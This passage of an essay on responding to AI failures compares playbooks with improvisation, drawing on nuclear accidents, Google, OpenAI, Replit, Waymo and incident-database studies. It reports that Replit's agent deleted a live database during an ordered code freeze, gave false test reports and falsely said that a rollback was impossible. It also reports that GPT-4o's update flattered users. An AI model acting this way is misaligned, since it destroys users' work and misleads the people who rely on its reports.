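Officials recognized the loss immediately because the building had been destroyed. They looked for a large space with power and good access, close to the site but outside the danger zone. They first worked from temporary quarters, including the police academy, and within days moved to Pier 92, a passenger-ship terminal on the Hudson River. The city had already arranged to use the pier on 12 September for a drill in handing out medicine after a biological attack.

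They modelled the new centre on the one they had lost. They kept its division of work and filled the pier with computers, telephones and furniture from companies and other government bodies. The city's digital maps were lost with the building, but Hunter College had a copy of the base map, and specialists used it to make new maps for the people working in the ruins. Wachtendorf later called this kind of effort reproductive improvisation, because people recreate something they used to have.

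Kendra and Wachtendorf conclude that the organisation survived the attack that destroyed its facility. They attribute the recovery partly to the ample space, equipment and staff in New York and its neighbours, which made up for the lack of a duplicate centre. Officials from different agencies also already knew one another, and people kept the roles they had held in the old building. None of this required anyone to foresee the attack, although much of it came from earlier planning and practice.

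The same office apparently relied on a plan in one emergency and improvised in another, only weeks apart. Richard Rotanz, who helped set up and run the centre on Pier 92, had directed the city's planning for bioterrorism. According to the introduction to a talk by Rotanz (2002), that work, which included a system for distributing medicine, enabled the city to handle the anthrax letters of the same autumn, though introductions to speakers tend to be generous.

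A sceptic could reply that the improvisers were making up for a planning mistake. The city had put its operations centre next to buildings that terrorists had bombed in 1993, and it had no backup site. If it had already had a second centre across the river, it would not have needed to improvise one. New York was also rich and could call on the whole country for help. The case shows only that people can rebuild a complicated organisation in a few days without a script when conditions are unusually favourable.

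### How incident command makes room for improvisation

New York's agencies could move into a ship terminal because their roles didn't depend on the building. The incident command system, a standard way of organising emergency responses, also defines roles that don't depend on a particular building. Californian firefighters developed it in the 1970s, and in 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security asked emergency responders at every level of government to use it. The IBM Center for the Business of Government's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* calls it a "hierarchical network" because it combines formal control with relationships between organisations.

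The system defines a small set of roles before any incident, which Son and colleagues list as five sections. Command sets the objectives, and operations carries out the work. Planning collects information and writes an action plan for the next period, logistics finds equipment and supplies, and finance tracks the costs. People therefore write the action plan during the emergency and replace it when the period ends.

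The roles in a fire response stay the same while the people, tasks and size of the organisation change. At a small fire, one officer may fill every role. As more crews arrive, she hands over some of them. When a more senior officer takes command, she might move to operations.

In a study published in 2001, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts examined how one fire department used the system. They found it remarkably flexible, even though it is bureaucratic, with ranks, rules and forms, which organisation theorists usually expect to make people rigid. As Son and colleagues summarise the study, the department could quickly build or alter its structure, switch people between roles and transfer authority. Authority could also move informally to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, even if that person held a lower rank. Supervisors allowed what Bigley and Roberts call constrained improvisation,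 in which crews invent their own tactics but pursue the task their superiors have set. For example, a commander might tell a crew to get everyone off the third floor and let the crew decide how. This depended on crews sharing an understanding of the incident, so that one crew's improvising didn't endanger another.

Software companies have borrowed parts of the system, including the title of incident commander, which appears in the Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart. At the wholesaler, the engineer would start as commander and do everything herself. Once the purchasing manager was awake, he would deal with the suppliers however he thought best, as long as he made no new promises. If the head of AI then took command, the engineer could go back to working on the agent. None of this requires a playbook for agents that negotiate discounts.

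Son and colleagues cite research by Buck and others (2006), who found that the system works well among similar organisations with clear goals and badly when the goals are vague or in conflict. Lutz and Lindell (2008) argue that it suits fires better than emergencies that also require evacuation and mass care. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried the standard model and revised it heavily. According to a report from the IBM Center for the Business of Government, the agency has to produce authoritative knowledge during a crisis, which requires a different structure from front-line work. AI incidents may resemble disease outbreaks in this respect. A fire crew can usually see what it is fighting, but people responding to an AI failure may have to investigate the cause for weeks while they contain the effects.

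### Survivorship, skill and trust

People tell stories about successful improvisers and forget many of the failures. Suppose improvisation works 30% of the time, and writers retell nine in ten successes but only one in ten failures. Out of 100 attempts, readers hear about 27 successes and seven failures, so improvisation appears to work 79% of the time.

Defenders of improvisation can point out that official inquiries also examine failures, and that Weick's most famous case is a failure. But when a playbook ends an incident in ten minutes, nobody writes a book about it or counts it as a disaster, so researchers who study disasters mostly see plans that failed. An inquiry may also record a failed improvisation as a breach of procedure. Collecting more stories won't correct these biases. That requires comparing how similar people handle the same emergency with and without a procedure that fits,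 as can be done with pilots in a flight simulator.

Some firefighters in New York also improvised, bravely going to the towers without orders, but the 9/11 Commission found that this made it harder for commanders to keep track of who was there. The commission recommended that emergency agencies nationwide adopt the incident command system, so it evidently wanted some structure around individual initiative.

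Improvisation also depends on expertise. Dodge had served with the Forest Service longer than anyone else in his crew. Weick notes that people under pressure usually fall back on their most practised responses, and running from a fire is one of them. A company that relies on one experienced engineer to improvise loses that ability when she is away. This objection is weaker if people can learn to improvise through training for surprise.

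Slack is harder to supply. People, time and equipment that nobody needs on an ordinary day look like waste, and a manager can cut them with no visible effect until an emergency. Playbooks cost much less to keep. Wildavsky would answer, correctly, that slack is useful in every emergency and a playbook in only one kind, but some firms can't afford slack. Organisations also differ in how much freedom they give their staff. Weick contrasts Forest Service crews, who relied on dispatchers and rules, with Park Service firefighters at the Grand Canyon, who could send themselves to a fire. The Forest Service crews marvelled at this freedom, and the Park Service firefighters marvelled at the force the Forest Service could assemble.

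Dodge's solution at Mann Gulch was sound but saved only him, which shows a further difficulty with improvisation. Colleagues can learn a written procedure beforehand, but an improviser has to explain an unfamiliar action to people who are frightened or busy and may have good reason to think it mad. Weick recommends building trust before the emergency, so that people will follow an order they don't yet understand, and having each member of a group learn the others' roles well enough to take them over. He observes that Sallee and Rumsey stayed together and lived, and suggests that a partner may matter more than an organisation when people fight fires.

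The same danger exists in an office. If the wholesaler's engineer blocks the agent's traffic at the firewall, a colleague who sees only a broken connection may try to help by restoring it. The engineer needs to tell her colleagues what she is doing and why, preferably before she does it.

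## The case for general procedures that do not depend on the cause

If a wholesaler's AI agent starts offering discounts it shouldn't, an engineer can block its email without knowing why. The block would help whether the cause was a badly worded instruction, a false entry in the agent's memory, or a message an attacker had hidden in an invoice. Advocates of general procedures want organisations to write down and practise steps like this. A system can fail in thousands of ways, but perhaps only half a dozen responses are useful in the first hour, so a short list can cover many of them.

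A symptom-based procedure starts from what responders observe, so they can follow it before they know the cause. The best-known examples come from nuclear power, where operators once had to find the cause before they could choose a procedure.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure in the cooling system, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

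Emergency pumps had started adding water automatically. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, concluded that there was too much water, and cut the flow. But steam was pushing the level up while the reactor ran short of water. The operators took more than two hours to close a second valve and stop the leak, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called it the worst accident in the history of commercial nuclear power.

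The plant's procedures made a misreading like this more dangerous. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident to know which procedure to follow. A small leak had one procedure, for example, and a loss of feedwater had another. An operator who chose the wrong one could follow every step correctly and still harm the reactor. Even the right procedure didn't help much if the equipment it required was broken.

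After the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry adopted procedures that have operators protect the reactor's vital functions before they diagnose the cause. For example, the procedures for reactors built by Westinghouse have operators check six functions in order of priority: whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the core is cool enough, whether the steam generators can carry heat away, whether the reactor's pressure boundary is sound, whether the containment building is sound, and whether the cooling system holds the right amount of water. If the core is too hot, operators follow the steps for cooling it, whatever the cause. The operators at Three Mile Island could have worked out from the temperature and pressure readings that the water was boiling, but they were concentrating on the level in one tank.

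Operators still look for the cause. Once they find one, such as a ruptured tube, they switch to the procedure for it and keep checking the vital functions in case the diagnosis is wrong. Specific playbooks therefore remain useful, but operators can act before they know which one applies. The general guidelines also don't explain how to start a pump. Lochbaum says those instructions belong in separate operating procedures, much as a playbook relies on runbooks. Workers keep checking the key readings, partly so that they can use equipment that was broken earlier but now works.

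*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an early technical report on the reforms, found the new approach promising in theory but raised the concern that different accidents can show the same symptoms. That matters when the accidents need different treatment. For example, rolling back the model won't correct a chatbot's wrong answers if they come from a contaminated document. General procedures also take considerable work to write. According to *Emergency operating procedure maintenance*, which looked at four utilities, a plant needed a technical basis for its procedures, a guide for the people writing them, a way to check them, and a training programme. Utilities managed this "with various degrees of success".

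### Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 was a much harder test of the reformed procedures. It struck at 14:46, and the three reactors then running at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. According to TEPCO, the plant's owner, operators in one control room waited for the shaking to stop and then started the normal shutdown procedure. The earthquake had cut the outside power supply, but diesel generators started within about a minute. The response largely followed the written procedures for about fifty minutes.

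Then a tsunami flooded the plant. Between 15:37 and 15:41, the generators for all three reactors stopped. At 15:50, the operators of Units 1 and 2 lost power to their instruments and could no longer read the water level, so they couldn't follow a procedure that depended on it. They worked in the dark and improvised. Workers took batteries from cars to power the gauges and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors, but all three cores melted. The gauge for Unit 1 came back that evening and showed water above the fuel, though later analysis indicates that the fuel was already exposed.

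Lochbaum notes that the crews had both kinds of post-1979 guidance, for preventing core damage and for limiting it. INPO (2012), the American nuclear industry's safety institute, concluded that neither TEPCO nor the wider industry was prepared to maintain vital safety functions in such extreme conditions. Before the accident, the industry had been highly confident that it could protect the core in any of what INPO calls the "anticipated accident scenarios". Symptom-based procedures had removed the need to guess the cause, but they still depended on operators having power, working gauges and equipment, and the tsunami knocked out most of these at once.

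Fukushima also shows why stopping a system may not be enough. The automatic shutdown worked, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops, and somebody has to keep cooling it. Most AI systems are much easier to leave switched off, but an organisation that stops one still has to ask which of the system's jobs can't wait.

### From reactors to software and AI

Jennifer Mace, an engineer at Google, described a similar idea for software outages in a 2020 article for O'Reilly. A "generic mitigation" is an action that reduces the damage from many kinds of outage, and its main feature is that "you don't need to fully understand your outage to use it". Engineers can return to an earlier version, send traffic away from a failing location, block one troublesome user, or have the service do less work instead of crashing. Taking such a step first relieves users while the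 investigation continues. Mace wants teams to measure how quickly they reduce the harm, because finding a cause faster is very hard.

She admits that responders need some diagnosis. For example, if a faulty new release is spreading from one data centre to the next, moving users to another data centre gains about half an hour before the fault reaches it too. She is also wary of improvising these tools, and warns that waiting until an outage to build a way to reduce the workload will always go badly.

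Chan and Cooper (2020), in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, read the records of 20 incidents at Google and interviewed the people who responded first. They report that the engineer on call always tries to "stop the bleeding" before looking for the underlying cause. In one incident, an engineer had traffic sent away from the failing locations, then found a faulty line of code and rolled back. She reduced the harm in under 20 minutes. In another, an engineer trying to give an overloaded service more capacity misunderstood the tool and removed a server instead. He thought the change was safe, so he didn't watch it closely, and errors rose elsewhere until a colleague found the connection. The study covers one unusually well-equipped company and leaves out security incidents and corrupted data, which are closer to many AI failures.

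For AI systems, the equivalent actions are to stop the system, roll it back, isolate it, revoke its access, or hand its work to people. An organisation could tie these actions to its vital functions. The wholesaler needs to pay its suppliers the right amount on time and to prevent anyone from making unauthorised promises in its name. Its procedure might require the engineer to remove the agent's right to send email if it writes to more than five outsiders in an hour, and to hold the payments and call an accounts clerk if they don't match approved invoices. She could follow either instruction without deciding whether she was dealing with an attack.

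Acting before the diagnosis is worthwhile, on average, when

chance that the action works × harm per hour × hours the diagnosis would take > cost of the action

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent's offers cost the wholesaler $500 an hour and finding the cause would take six hours. Blocking the agent's email has a 90% chance of working, so it saves $2,700 on average and costs almost nothing. Stopping the agent entirely is certain to work and saves $3,000, but if the late payments bring $5,000 in penalties, the company ends up $2,000 worse off. General actions suit AI failures partly because these failures can take weeks to diagnose, and the saving grows with the time diagnosis would take. The formula also has to count the harm from any evidence the action destroys and any new fault it causes, as in Google's second incident.

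These actions are available only if someone has built them into the system. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, recommends "bounded deployment", which means giving an AI system narrow permissions, limited access to tools, barriers around it, a way to roll back, and points where a human must approve its actions. It also recommends that the system remain recoverable when monitoring data is poor and responders lack information. Three incidents from 2025 show how well such remedies worked in practice.

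### ChatGPT's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

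OpenAI did all this without fully knowing why the model had become too agreeable. Several days later, it had only an early assessment that a number of changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the rollback, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of them would have had the flawed version for longer if the company had waited to find the cause.

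OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but no test before launch measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. These results showed whether people enjoyed the answers but not whether the answers were good for them, so they misled OpenAI somewhat as the valve light had misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

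Staff had to invent little beyond new wording for the system prompt, because they could fix the rest by rolling back the model. Conditions were about as good as they could be, since one company ran every copy of the model and had a working version from the week before. Even so, some users had the update for as long as five days, and a rollback cannot withdraw advice that a person has already acted on. OpenAI's account is the only detailed one from inside, and it does not include a measurement of how much the prompt change helped.

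### The deleted database

Three months later, a rollback rescued a customer of Replit, whose AI agent writes software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent more than 100 hours building an app with it. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July 2025, when Lemkin complained of fake data and false test reports. The agent then deleted the app's live database during a "code freeze", a period in which Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The account on SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

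Replit had expected the agent to make mistakes and had prepared a general remedy. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said customers could restore a whole project from backup with one click. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that would also undo changes to the database. Replit's preventive measures were weaker. It used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The freeze also existed only as typed instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit's software could not enforce it.

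The remedy was available, but Lemkin nearly didn't use it. When he asked about recovery, the agent falsely replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Masad later explained that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records "significant data loss" and a delay in recovery. The loss seems to have been temporary, since SaaStr, the injured party, describes the recovery as successful. The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for what it calls a "swiftly created pet project".

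Lemkin could recover with an existing method, but he had to stop trusting the system that had failed, which is harder when that system is also the source of advice on recovery. A printed page with the steps for restoring a backup would have served him better than a conversation with the agent. Thapa and colleagues describe a more dangerous version of this problem in a hypothetical example. An electricity company's staff use an AI assistant to diagnose faults, and an attacker corrupts the documents it draws on. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation that looks consistent with the written procedure, and a tired operator accepts it.

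On 20 July, Masad publicly promised separate databases for testing and live use, and a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV also quotes him promising a postmortem. By 1 August, Replit (2025) had given the agent access to its documentation. These specific repairs to known causes came after the general remedy had restored the data.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

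Waymo's driverless taxis had a general remedy, which was to stop and ask a human, but it contributed to the problem on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they wait for a remote worker to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a surge in confirmation requests caused a backlog.

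Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller timeline on 30 January. San Francisco's emergency services responded two weeks later through the city's transport agency, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
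| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in their way |
| About 3 pm | Waymo's own facilities lose power, and it starts calling some cars back |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
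| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of driverless cars causing trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, officials heard at a hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

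San Francisco disputed Waymo's claim that the outage was a novel challenge, and the city has the better argument about the general type of event. It has planned for years for a major earthquake, which would also cut the power. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping in traffic before August 2023. In June 2025, emergency dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times in one afternoon without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after a text message from the mayor. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights, and its confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages, but it wrote the rule when it had far fewer cars and hadn't adapted it to the larger fleet.

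Suspending the service was the obvious second remedy, but it came about an hour after the surge began and took time to have any effect. Unlike a chatbot that OpenAI switches off, a taxi that stops working is still in the road, so Waymo's staff had to tell the cars to park and then bring them back in waves. Firefighters and other city workers improvised more, moving stranded cars themselves. When the hotline failed, the mayor contacted the company directly.

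Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. This symptom-based trigger would probably have led to an earlier suspension. Staff can also mark part of a city as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

### What the general remedies depend on

Rollback needs an earlier good state, which OpenAI and Replit both had. Waymo didn't, because its software was the same as before the city's traffic lights went dark, and an older version would have met the same conditions. Backups also expire. Replit's *Data recovery* page lists seven days of history for a live database on one of its plans, so if an agent corrupted records unnoticed for eight days, there might be no clean copy left. Some failures also do their damage too quickly, or too permanently, for any of these remedies to help.

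The off switch has to work independently of the system that has failed. Lemkin's freeze didn't, since he could only ask the agent to obey it. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled both the generators and the gauges operators needed to decide what to do next. San Francisco's power cut may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and the cars need a connection to reach their remote helpers. Waymo's own accounts give the number of requests as the cause and don't mention lost connections, so it isn't clear how much the network disruption mattered. But an event could cut the cars off from their helpers, and a fallback that begins with a request for help would then fail everywhere at once.

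Handing the work to people requires people who can do it. ChatGPT's rollback did not need them because the older model took over. Waymo relied partly on firefighters and police officers, and SFCTA reports that the company and the city now agree it relied on them too much. The wholesaler would need a clerk who still knows how to pay an invoice by hand, and people lose that skill when a machine does the job every day.

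There must also be enough of these people. A hypothetical team of ten, each taking 30 seconds per request, can handle 20 requests a minute. It keeps up easily with 15 a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait another 15 minutes. A moderate overload therefore causes long delays, and each stalled car can add to them by holding up others in traffic. Ground News' *Waymo Execs Testify at San Francisco City Hall About Their Vehicles' Actions* carries a report that about 70 remote dispatchers served Waymo's global fleet and that the outage overwhelmed the system. The hotline had the same weakness. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

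Waymo could hire more people to handle requests, but they would have little to do on an ordinary day. Its blackout setting instead reduces the number of requests. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. The exercises may be the more useful requirement, because the confirmation rule seemed sound until several hundred cars used it at once.

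A general procedure also goes out of date when the system changes. After Fukushima, the US nuclear regulator surveyed the country's plants about their guidelines for severe accidents. Lochbaum, who had taught the subject to the regulator's staff, reports that every plant had the guidelines and 92% had trained workers to use them. But only 77% repeated the training, 75% updated the guidelines after plant modifications, and 60% had used them in an exercise. Under the guidelines at Watts Bar in Tennessee, operators were supposed to prevent an explosion by switching on devices that remove hydrogen, but the owner had stopped maintaining those devices and was planning to take them out.

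Replit's customers could make a similar mistake. In July 2025, according to Replit's guide, a rollback also restored the database. Replit has since separated the two databases. It says that rolling back to a checkpoint now "never touches your production database", so customers have to restore live data with a different tool. The separation makes another accidental deletion less likely, but anyone who wrote down the old remedy now has the wrong instructions.

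## How many AI failures fell outside the expected categories

OpenAI, Replit and Waymo all had kinds of trouble that somebody had foreseen. If most AI failures are like these, organisations can prepare for specific kinds of failure. Wildavsky's case for spending on resilience instead is much stronger if most failures are surprises. Across several counts published by researchers, the share of failures outside the expected categories ranges from about 1% to 76%.

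The range is so wide mainly because the researchers count different things. An expected category is a type of failure or response that somebody named in a risk list, taxonomy or playbook before the event. Researchers can compare an incident with these lists by the harm it did, the mechanism that caused the harm, or the response it needed. The same incident can be expected in one respect and new in another. The wholesaler's invoice agent created a risk of financial loss, which is on nearly every list of harms, but through a mechanism that the company's folder didn't cover. Blocking the agent's email is a standard response, but there is no standard way to deal with the suppliers who accepted its offers.

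Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, got three very different answers from 499 publicly reported incidents. They sorted the harms into 41 types, and only one was missing from earlier researchers' lists: the flooding of places meant for human work, as when several magazines closed their online submissions after an influx of poor AI-written material. The list of mechanisms they started from was much less complete. It covered engineering failures, but 301 of the incidents (60%) involved a problem with how people used the AI, such as fraud or passing off its output as human work, so the researchers had to write new categories. Yet they found only six incidents (1.2%) in which a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use.

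The 60% figure overstates the surprise, because people had warned about AI-assisted fraud for years. It was missing from the starting list only because that list was about engineering. The 1.2% figure is probably too low, since it's rarely clear from a news report what a developer anticipated.

### Where the cases come from

Most of the counts are based on public collections of incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in November 2020 and modelled on aviation's accident records, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a third. Researchers at MIT run a tracker that re-sorts the AI Incident Database's cases.

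| Collection | How cases enter it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a case; volunteer editors review it and group media reports of the same event | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Software gathers cases from news media around the world in near real time | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, plus hazards |
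| AIAAIC Repository | Members of the public submit cases, and people review them | Sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model classifies the AI Incident Database's reports | The same as the AI Incident Database |

All four databases depend largely on what becomes public. Li and colleagues expect them to contain too many deepfakes, which make good stories, and too few failures during development, which companies have little reason to disclose. Harms that build up over years, such as the loss of a skill, have no single event to report. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Like disaster research, the databases therefore probably miss most of the incidents that people ended quickly by using a playbook.

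The labels in the databases are also unreliable. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 AIAAIC cases, used only reports labelled as privacy or ethics issues. When the researchers checked 20 random reports without those labels, 12 fitted the study's definitions. The study also found that AIAAIC contains most of the incidents in the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, so two studies that agree may be counting many of the same events.

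Many of the entries are also not failures that anyone could recover from in the usual sense. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which hosts the tracker, reports that about half the incidents were intentional and that the AI systems involved were most often built to generate deepfake videos. When a fraudster fakes an executive's face, the video generator works as intended, so there is no system to restore, and the victim needs help from a bank and the police. By contrast, Brennen counted incidents up to 2021 and found no attacker in 95% of them. The definitions differ, but the mix of cases has evidently changed a great deal, and this changes any estimate of the share of failures that were unexpected.

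### Responses that were missing from the frameworks

The most relevant question for people who write playbooks is whether anyone had listed the responses that organisations ended up using. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering it. For the study, a language model, GPT-5-mini, searched 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC for every action that an article explicitly described as a response, and found at least one in 6,893 of them.

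Popchanovska and colleagues compared these actions with an existing taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk. The taxonomy groups 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories, such as model security, staged deployment and incident response. The researchers had GPT-5-mini propose categories for the responses reported in the news, in batches of 2,000 incidents. They then checked the proposals by hand against the 23 subcategories and added nine new subcategories for responses that didn't match. The model then gave each article up to five of the resulting 32 labels.

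It assigned 23,994 labels, or about three and a half per article. Of these, 14,365 belonged to the original subcategories and 9,629 to the new ones, so the share outside the original taxonomy was

9,629 ÷ 23,994 = 40%

The paper gives a larger figure, 67%, because it divides the new labels by the old ones:

9,629 ÷ 14,365 = 67%

This ratio measures how much the added subcategories increased the number of labels. It isn't a share of responses, since it would be 100% if half the labels were new and would exceed 100% if more than half were.

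The 40% includes many actions that no engineer would take during an incident. Three of the nine new subcategories are clearly operational: restricting or withdrawing a system, limiting where or how people may use it, and investigating the cause. Five cover court cases and police action, regulators' orders and fines, compensation and other financial measures, exclusion from markets, and denials of responsibility. The ninth, training and support, ranges from retraining staff to counselling victims.

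The two totals don't separate operational responses from the rest, so they show only that the operational share is at most 40%. If all nine new subcategories were equally common, the three operational ones would account for about 3,200 labels, or 13% of the total, but the true figure could be well above or below that. Newspapers probably report lawsuits more readily than rollbacks, which would lower the operational share.

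A response can be new to the taxonomy without being surprising, as Air Canada's was. After an incident with its chatbot, the airline owed US$482 in refunds, plus legal costs, and suspended the chatbot entirely. Compensation and withdrawal both fit the new subcategories, but neither is hard to think of. The original taxonomy had a subcategory for incident response, which could arguably have included switching a system off. The frameworks behind it mostly recommended ways to manage risk and were not predictions of what companies would do after a failure.

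The 40% is therefore better understood as the gap between what frameworks recommend and what journalists see organisations do. The gap still matters to anyone drafting a playbook from those frameworks, because they might write a lot about testing and documentation but little about who may withdraw the product or answer a claim for compensation.

The labelling seems fairly stable. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 classified texts by hand, and changing the model's instructions shifted the categories' shares by only 1 to 3%. Counting articles is a bigger problem, because a famous lawsuit can contribute dozens of labels and an obscure shutdown only one. Someone may also have responded to the failures in the 2,812 articles (29%) that mentioned no response.

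### The risks on the lists and the harms in the news

The highest estimate of unpreparedness, 76% of incidents, is also one of the oldest. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, a blog post from the AI Incident Database, argued that existing processes, such as laboratory tests and independent certification, were ready for only the 24% of incidents that concerned physical health and safety. It attributed the rest to "failures of imagination" or to engineering teams that didn't include the kinds of people their systems harmed. But the estimate counts every psychological, political or civil-liberties harm as one society had no way to handle, which was harsh even then, and risk lists now include all of these harms.

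Each list is still incomplete on its own. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, up from 967 risks and 43 frameworks in an earlier edition, and sorted them into 24 subdomains. The average framework covered eight subdomains, and the range was one to 20. Only about five frameworks (7%) mentioned multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and, for example, collude or pass errors on to one another.

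A company that relied on one average framework would thus have no entry for two-thirds of the subdomains. Far fewer than two-thirds of its incidents would be surprises, though, because incidents cluster. The AI Incident Database applies an earlier version of the same taxonomy to 988 incidents, and the five most common subdomains account for 750 of them:

| Subdomain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 |
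| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 |
| False or misleading information | 105 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 |

A framework that covered only these five subdomains would include 76% of the incidents. This gives some support to the case for playbooks, since it suggests that a short list of common problems can cover most failures. But the other 18 subdomains include the use of AI in weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals, where a single incident could matter more than hundreds of others. Slattery and colleagues did not estimate how likely or how severe any of the risks were.

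The version that the AI Incident Database uses has no subdomain for multi-agent risks. A multi-agent failure would have to go under another heading, where it would look like a known type of incident. One such failure was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models.

The most detailed comparison of expected and actual harms also draws on Hugging Face's website. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 of the site's model cards, in which developers describe their models. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the details the template requested. The rest mentioned 37,401 risks, including repeats. The researchers compared these with the 967 risks in the earlier edition of the MIT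 repository and with 869 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database by January 2025.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of the AI system itself, discrimination and toxic content | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
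| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The top row combines two of the taxonomy's categories, and the researchers' 40% is the remainder after subtracting the rows below it. For the developers' mentions to match the incidents, about 30 percentage points would have to move from the top row to the others, mostly to malicious use. For the researchers' risks to match, at least 23 points would have to move, largely away from socioeconomic harm.

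These differences in emphasis don't show that 30% or 23% of the incidents were unexpected. Every incident fitted one of the seven categories, and developers had mentioned risks in every category. The researchers may also be right to worry about economic and environmental harms, which take years to develop and seldom appear as news events. About 96% of the developers' risk sections were exact duplicates of others, so their column largely reflects the standard text that came with popular models.

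More practically, the comparison can be used to check whether the available playbooks match the incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI's six sample playbooks, for instance, cover only attacks. In Rao and colleagues' data, security vulnerabilities and attacks account for about 1% of incidents, compared with 7% for leaks and other exposure of private information. The 1% is surely too low, since companies prefer to keep attacks quiet and the count ends before the rise in AI-related attacks in 2026. Even so, an organisation that adopted only those six playbooks would have no playbook for most of the incidents that reach the news.

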